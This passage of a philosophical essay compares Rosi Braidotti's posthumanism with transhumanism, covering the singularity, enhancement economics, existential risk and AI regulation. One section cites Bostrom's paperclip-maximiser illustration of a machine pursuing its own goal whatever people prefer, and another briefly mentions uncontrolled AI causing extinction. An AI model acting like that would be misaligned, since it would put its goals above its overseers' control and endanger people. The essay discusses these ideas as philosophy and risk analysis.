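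Braidotti rejects "linear teleological ideas of evolution", which treat the history of life as progress towards a goal. Her example is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution was converging on a final point of unity. She prefers the idea of many possible paths, none of them fixed in advance, and said at Yale that "there is no linear time". This is a good objection to Kurzweil's six epochs, which resemble Teilhard's scheme. It doesn't apply to Good's argument, which requires only a process whose results speed it up. A nuclear chain reaction speeds itself up in this way without having a goal. The engineers and machines that do the redesigning must aim at better designs, but they can succeed even if history has no goal.

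Roden argues that philosophers like Braidotti have particular reason to keep the possibility open. His own view, which he calls speculative posthumanism, is that descendants of present-day humans, including artificial ones, could cease to be human through technical change. He does not claim that they would be better. This raises a difficulty for transhumanists that he calls an impasse. If such beings were, in Vinge's words, "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", transhumanists could not evaluate them, yet it would be irresponsible to ignore them, since transhumanists' own policies might help to produce them.

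Critical posthumanists such as Hayles reply that there is no fixed human nature for technology to leave behind, because people have always formed themselves with tools. Roden accepts this premise but argues that if human thought depends on inventions such as language, a different invention could change it beyond recognition. He imagines people who think together in a shared virtual reality, using continuously varying images instead of words, until nobody outside the group can translate their thoughts.

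To explain how this could happen, Roden relies on Deleuze, Braidotti's teacher, who described living populations as varied systems that can always turn into something else. Roden concludes that nobody can judge the posthuman by reflection alone, and that we have to start "becoming just a little posthuman" to find out. Braidotti similarly writes that "we do not know what posthuman bodies can do" and recommends experiments. She can therefore criticise a particular experiment, but she has no grounds for dismissing radical change as a fantasy in advance.

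Roden (2018) makes the criterion more precise in *Disconnection at the Limit*, defining posthumans as agents that technology has disconnected from human social systems. A robot remains what he calls a "wide human" as long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist. By this test, an uploaded accountant who still needed her job to pay for electricity would be a wide human, even without a biological body. Braidotti, who defines subjects by their relations, should find this easier to work with than Bostrom's list of capacities.

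### Autonomous machines and their values

Braidotti complained in 2013 that theorists who attribute moral intentions to technology had neglected how autonomous machines already were. She took her evidence from a June 2012 article in *The Economist* on morals and machines. The magazine expected people to move from being "in the loop", where they control a robot's decisions, to being "on the loop", where they only monitor it. One of its examples was the Samson Remote Weapon Station, an Israeli gun that used sensors to spot its targets and could have worked without a human operator.

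Braidotti denies, however, that this autonomy brings good values with it. Verbeek had credited technologies with a kind of moral intention, and she replies that they are "normatively neutral". *The Economist* suggested that robot soldiers would not commit rape or burn down houses in anger. That may be true, but a lack of anger would not make them merciful, and Braidotti considers it at best an open question whether autonomous machines will make moral decisions.

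Bostrom defended a similar thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), though neither he nor Braidotti draws the comparison in these works. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His best-known illustration is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both he and Braidotti reject the idea that becoming more intelligent will make machines good.

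Braidotti and Bostrom draw different conclusions from this. Braidotti's term "neutral" suggests a tool whose values come from the people using it. Bostrom's paperclip machine already has a goal, and would pursue it whatever people came to prefer. "Neutral" fits a gun whose operator can switch it off better than it fits a system with its own aims. Since Braidotti also holds that machines have begun to act as agents, she needs some account of how an agent's aims can go wrong, and Bostrom's thesis provides one.

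### What the AI of 2026 changes

The singularity argument looked much more speculative in 2013 than it does now. As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. They have also solved open problems in mathematics. Researchers still disagree about how soon AI could keep improving itself without human help.

These developments bear on whether machines can take over the work of improving machines, and they give anyone who dismissed that as fantasy in 2013 reason to reconsider. They are much less relevant to uploading, since nobody built these systems by copying a particular person's brain. They also show that a system without a living body can do original mathematics. That is a problem for the view that reasoning requires a living body, but Braidotti had already allowed for thinking in technological networks, and her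 claim about embodiment concerns what makes someone a self.

Braidotti's objection to the aim of leaving the body is separate from the question of whether uploading is possible, so no proof or forecast can settle it. Someone could expect uploading to work within a few decades and still think that wanting it shows contempt for the body, or could think it impossible and regret that.

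## The objection that enhancement serves capital and ignores inequality

Braidotti also objects to enhancement on economic grounds, whether the product is a memory drug or an uploaded mind. She asks who sells it, who can afford it and what sort of economy it strengthens. In a 2021 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)*, she called transhumanism "the ethos of advanced capitalism".

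### Living matter as capital

Braidotti uses the economist Yann Moulier Boutang's term "cognitive capitalism" for an economy that profits mainly from knowledge, data and the codes of living matter. Once a laboratory can read the genetic information in a cell, a company can store it, recombine it and sell the result. Companies can do much the same with information from people's DNA tests, brain scans and social media. Braidotti calls data banks of this kind "the true capital today", and uses the term "life-mining" to describe searching them for types of people worth investing in or watching.

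An investor who values living things for their information has little reason to care which species the information comes from, since a bacterial gene may earn more than a human one. Braidotti calls this kind of post-anthropocentrism "opportunistic" because profit is its only motive. In an essay for the Berggruen Institute's *Cosmic Bells*, she describes the outcome as a "new equality of exploitation" between humans and other living things.

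In one illustration, Braidotti compares farm subsidies with incomes, using newspaper figures from 2003. The European Union paid $803 a year for each cow and Japan paid $2,555, while national income per person was $120 in Ethiopia and $360 in Bangladesh. The comparison is shocking but weak evidence about markets, because governments paid these subsidies, partly to protect farmers from market prices.

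The law also still separates people from other animals. Harvard obtained an American patent on the oncomouse in 1988, but no company can patent or buy a person. Braidotti allows for this, since she writes that the economy blurs the distinction between humans and other species "when it comes to profiting from them", not that it erases it.

### The pilot and the call-centre worker

Braidotti treats transhumanism as part of how this economy advertises itself. She writes that "techno-transcendence", the hope of rising above human limits through technology, has joined with "a consumer-oriented brand of liberal individualism" in the imagination of global capitalism. The ideal customer keeps buying ways to improve themselves. Braidotti reproduces a picture of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man on a Starbucks cup and suggests a motto for him, "I shop therefore I am!"

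She contrasts this image with two kinds of cyborg, beings that are part organism and part machine. One is glamorous, like the pilot of a fighter jet. The other belongs to the "digital proletariat", the underpaid workers who keep the high-tech economy going "without ever accessing it themselves". Elsewhere in the book she describes phoning a bank and, after the recorded menus, reaching a human voice in a call centre in a poorer country. Suppose the person who answers wears a headset and reads from a script that software selects. The worker is joined to a machine as closely as the pilot is, but it mainly saves the bank money instead of extending her abilities as the pilot's does his.

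Alexander Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, develops this point in *Transcendent Conformity*, arguing that competitive capitalism narrows the meaning of "enhancement" to what serves its own aims. Employers would be interested in a drug that let people concentrate for twelve hours, but few companies would sponsor one that made people content with less. If Thomas is right, even people who choose freely among enhancements can choose only from those that others have selected for profit.

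In *Posthuman Feminism*, under the heading "The Transhumanist Delusion", Braidotti contrasted transhumanism with her own feminism. According to ArtReview, she argues in the book that transhumanism remains indebted to the Enlightenment project of "social and political emancipation". This is in tension with the economic objection, since a movement indebted to that project should address inequality.

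Braidotti later argues that transhumanism contradicts itself because it promises to liberate humanity but relies on billionaires to do so. She borrows the word "technofeudalism" from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who compares the owners of digital platforms to feudal lords collecting rent. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes that many powerful figures at companies such as Google, PayPal and SpaceX have associations with transhumanism.

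Braidotti overstates the case, however. In her Berggruen Institute essay, she names Elon Musk as the movement's most visible political spokesperson and Bostrom and James Lovelock as its "chief scientists", and asserts that transhumanists consider neither the environmental nor the social consequences of enhancement. But Lovelock did not ignore the environment. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the earth and its living things as a single self-regulating system.

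### "Whose crisis is it?"

At Yale, Braidotti asked people who talk about the survival of humanity, "Whose crisis is it?" She doubted that anyone could speak of a single "we" facing extinction, and suspected that some of the anxiety was a fear of losing privileges. Braidotti (2025) makes a similar complaint about technology companies in *Posthuman Ethics for AI*. She says their "corporate pan-humanism" appeals to a vulnerable humanity whose interests coincide with the market's.

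In 2013 Braidotti had been more dismissive, writing that any talk of extinction "seems downright silly" with the human population reaching its eighth billion. The size of the population is a poor reason for confidence in human survival, though she immediately qualified the remark by mentioning climate change and repeating Bertrand Russell's Cold War question of whether Man has a future.

Large numbers protect a species from dangers that strike its members separately. If each of a thousand people had an independent one-in-two chance of dying, the chance that all of them would die is one-half to the thousandth power, which is practically zero. But if a single event that would kill everyone had a one-in-two chance of happening, the chance that all would die is one-half, whether there are a thousand people or eight billion. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in nineteenth-century North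 America, yet the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914.

By 2022 Braidotti was describing humanity as united by a threat of extinction and divided by access to the resources for meeting it. That is a better way to put her question. An engineered virus or uncontrolled AI that killed everyone would kill the pilot and the call-centre worker alike, so in that sense the crisis would belong to both. But the worker would have had no say in whether anyone built it, and would have received little of the profit if it had worked. Most disasters also don't cause extinction, and these usually kill more of the poor.

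Braidotti also accuses transhumanists of "long termism", meaning that they aim at a distant future while neglecting the damage to the earth today. The charge has some basis in Bostrom's work. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he considered how many people could live if civilisation spread to other stars. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, delaying that expansion by more than ten million years would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk (the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential) by one percentage point. On this reasoning, almost any present injustice looks small unless it affects the long-term future.

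Yet the calculation counts every life equally, so it doesn't favour the rich. Concern for the distant future also doesn't always compete with concern for the present, since climate policy serves both. But they do compete when money or attention is scarce, and Braidotti is right to ask who then decides how much the call-centre worker's wages matter compared with people who may never exist.

### What transhumanists propose about access

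If transhumanism suits the owners of technology companies, that is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't settle whether those claims are true or whether longer lives would be good. Drug companies profit from insulin, for example, and it still keeps diabetics alive.

Enhancement isn't necessarily linked to capitalism either. Several early advocates of remaking the human body were socialists, including the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. The Russian physician and revolutionary Alexander Bogdanov founded an institute for blood transfusion in Moscow in 1926, hoping that people could rejuvenate one another by exchanging blood. He died two years later after an exchange with a student. His experiment failed, but enhancement that people share with each other is closer to Braidotti's relational ideal than anything a consumer might buy.

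Braidotti can reply that she is talking about the effects of enhancement in the world as it is. She writes that enhancements "do not happen in a vacuum", and they arrive in societies where wealth and power are already unequal. On The Good Robot, she asked "who decides, who gets to be enhanced". Posada Kubissa also raises the question of access, and notes that Fukuyama has warned of a society divided between the enhanced and everyone else. Braidotti compares the worries of Fukuyama and other writers about technology to moral panic, but on this point she is closer to him than she usually admits.

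Some transhumanists have answered this objection. Bostrom argued in "Transhumanist Values" (2003) that everyone should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it would be worse if only a small elite had it. In "Human Genetic Enhancements", from the same year, he suggested that governments could subsidise genetic enhancements or provide them free to the children of poor parents. The sociologist James Hughes, who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom, went further in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He defends a "democratic transhumanism" in which the state regulates enhancements for safety and makes them available to everyone through public health care. Braidotti's 2025 claim that the transhumanist project ignores "any social and economic issues" is therefore wrong about both men.

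Wide access would not solve everything. Bostrom himself separates enhancements that help whoever has them from those that help only by giving people an advantage over others. A stronger immune system is useful even if everybody has one, and perhaps more so, because fewer people would spread disease. Extra height brings little advantage if everyone else is taller too. An attention drug could have both kinds of benefit. If ten applicants for one job all take it, they may all enjoy their reading more, but nine will still not get the job.

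Both men's proposals also leave a political difficulty unsolved. The first buyers of a powerful enhancement would probably be rich. If it made them better at earning and persuading, they could use those advantages to oppose the taxes that would pay for everyone else's. Hughes relies on democratic governments to prevent this, while Braidotti doubts that governments now have enough control over the companies concerned. They could disagree about political power in this way even if they agreed about the value of a longer life.

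### Enhancement, AI and wages

Two economic trends lend some support to Braidotti's worry about concentrated wealth. Building the most capable AI systems has become so expensive that few organisations can afford it, and the share of national income going to workers in the United States has fallen since the beginning of the century.

High costs are not evidence that AI is profitable, though. Labour's share of income was also falling well before today's AI systems existed, so AI cannot fully explain the decline.

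Both trends are also only loosely related to human enhancement. Most of the money spent on AI goes to machines that do work, and very little goes to improving people's own abilities. Braidotti tends to treat enhancement, AI and the settlement of Mars as parts of one transhumanist project. The same people often fund them, but making memory drugs free would not help a worker who lost her job to software rather than to an enhanced human.

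### Criticism from the left

Not everyone who shares Braidotti's hostility to corporate power thinks her philosophy helps. Thomas agrees that transhumanists are too confident, and argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that they take it on faith that enhancement will do more good than harm. But he also thinks they can co-opt posthumanist theory for their own purposes.

If humans have always been mixed up with their tools and have no fixed nature, a company selling brain implants can present its product as a continuation of that history. The company could also advertise with Braidotti's own description of affirmative ethics as a "big 'yes' to multiple ways of transforming the human". *Humanism strikes back?* (2025) gives a related warning about generative AI, that posthumanists risk promoting technologies which revive the humanist and human-centred expansion they oppose. Braidotti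 does have a defence, since she insists that her experiments with the self are "non-profit". This condition excludes the company but would not exclude a transhumanist charity.

Critics also question who is supposed to do the resisting. According to ArtReview, Braidotti claims that posthuman feminism is better at analysing power because it has given up both the autonomous individual and "the socialist ideal of the privileged revolutionary subject". The reviewer replies that a working class with nothing to lose but its chains was never privileged. An essay in *Historical Materialism*, a Marxist journal, argues that resisting corporate power requires humanism.

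A good practical argument supports that view. Warehouse workers who object to software that times their every movement are likely to say that they are human beings, not machines. That objection is easy to understand, and it relies on the distinction Braidotti wants to blur. She could answer, correctly, that appeals to humanity have often left out women, migrants and colonised peoples. But when Toussaint L'Ouverture faced such an exclusion, he kept the principle of equality and demanded that the French apply it. The history Braidotti describes gives excluded people reason both to distrust those who speak for humanity and to claim the word for themselves.

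### Affirmative ethics in practice

Braidotti's practical recommendations are more conventional than her philosophy. She says that technological change requires "participation, inclusion, consultation, and regulation", and names the European Commission's proposals as one model for regulating AI. She also wants alternatives to the big companies' systems, with open access, decentralised networks and community-run projects. She does not explain in the essay how such projects would pay for computing on the scale the big companies can afford.

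Braidotti observes that AI systems can treat people who differ from the majority in the data as "error" or "noise", and she is particularly concerned about face recognition and automated border control. Collecting more varied data could reduce these errors, but a system that recognised migrants' faces more accurately might also make it easier to detain them. Affirmative ethics gives a reason to object to the accurate system as well, because detention takes away people's power to act with others.

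In her Berggruen Institute essay, Braidotti proposes that communities decide democratically how to use enhancement, and says that some may refuse it altogether. She cites Indigenous nations that assert control over their own data. Local control would keep outsiders from imposing a single model of progress on a community. It would not necessarily protect a member who wanted a treatment that her neighbours had voted against, and Braidotti doesn't say whether she could still have it. Refusing enhancement would also do little to protect a community from dangers that cross borders.

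In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) use Braidotti's idea of the relational subject to propose a "relational impact assessment" for companion chatbots, which would examine users' attachment to them. The seven sets of AI governance rules they compared all treat a conversation with a companion as the use of a tool. One of their cases is Replika, an app whose maker changed its chatbots' personalities in 2023. They cite a Harvard Business School study which found that such changes harmed users' mental health. They do not claim that the chatbots are conscious, and their argument doesn't require it, because a company can damage a relationship that matters to a user even if the chatbot feels nothing.

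Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Braidotti's work to the foundations of European law. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, aims to promote "human-centric" AI. The expert group that did preparatory work for the Act explained the term by saying that human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status". The group's definition also includes the environment and other living beings as parts of "the human ecosystem". Krištofík objects that this definition values nature only for supporting people and sets humans against machines when the two now form a single network.

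Krištofík would replace this foundation with an "ontocentric" one, which starts from everything that exists, not just humans. He combines Braidotti's ideas with those of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who sat on the expert group and criticised its approach. He argues that giving up the division between human and machine would protect human values better. Somewhat awkwardly, Braidotti had recommended the Commission's approach a year earlier, though one can support a law and still dislike the philosophy behind it.

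The change of foundation would matter in some cases. If a data centre takes its water from a river, a human-centric regulator can limit this for the sake of people downstream and their descendants, while an ontocentric one could protect the river even if nobody lived there. It is less clear how the change would help a woman whom a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan. Under the present definition her claim is simple, because she has a moral status that the software lacks. Krištofík wants to keep protecting people like her and does not argue for legal personhood for AI, so he still needs a reason to put her interests before the software's. The obvious reason is the special status of human beings, which he criticises.
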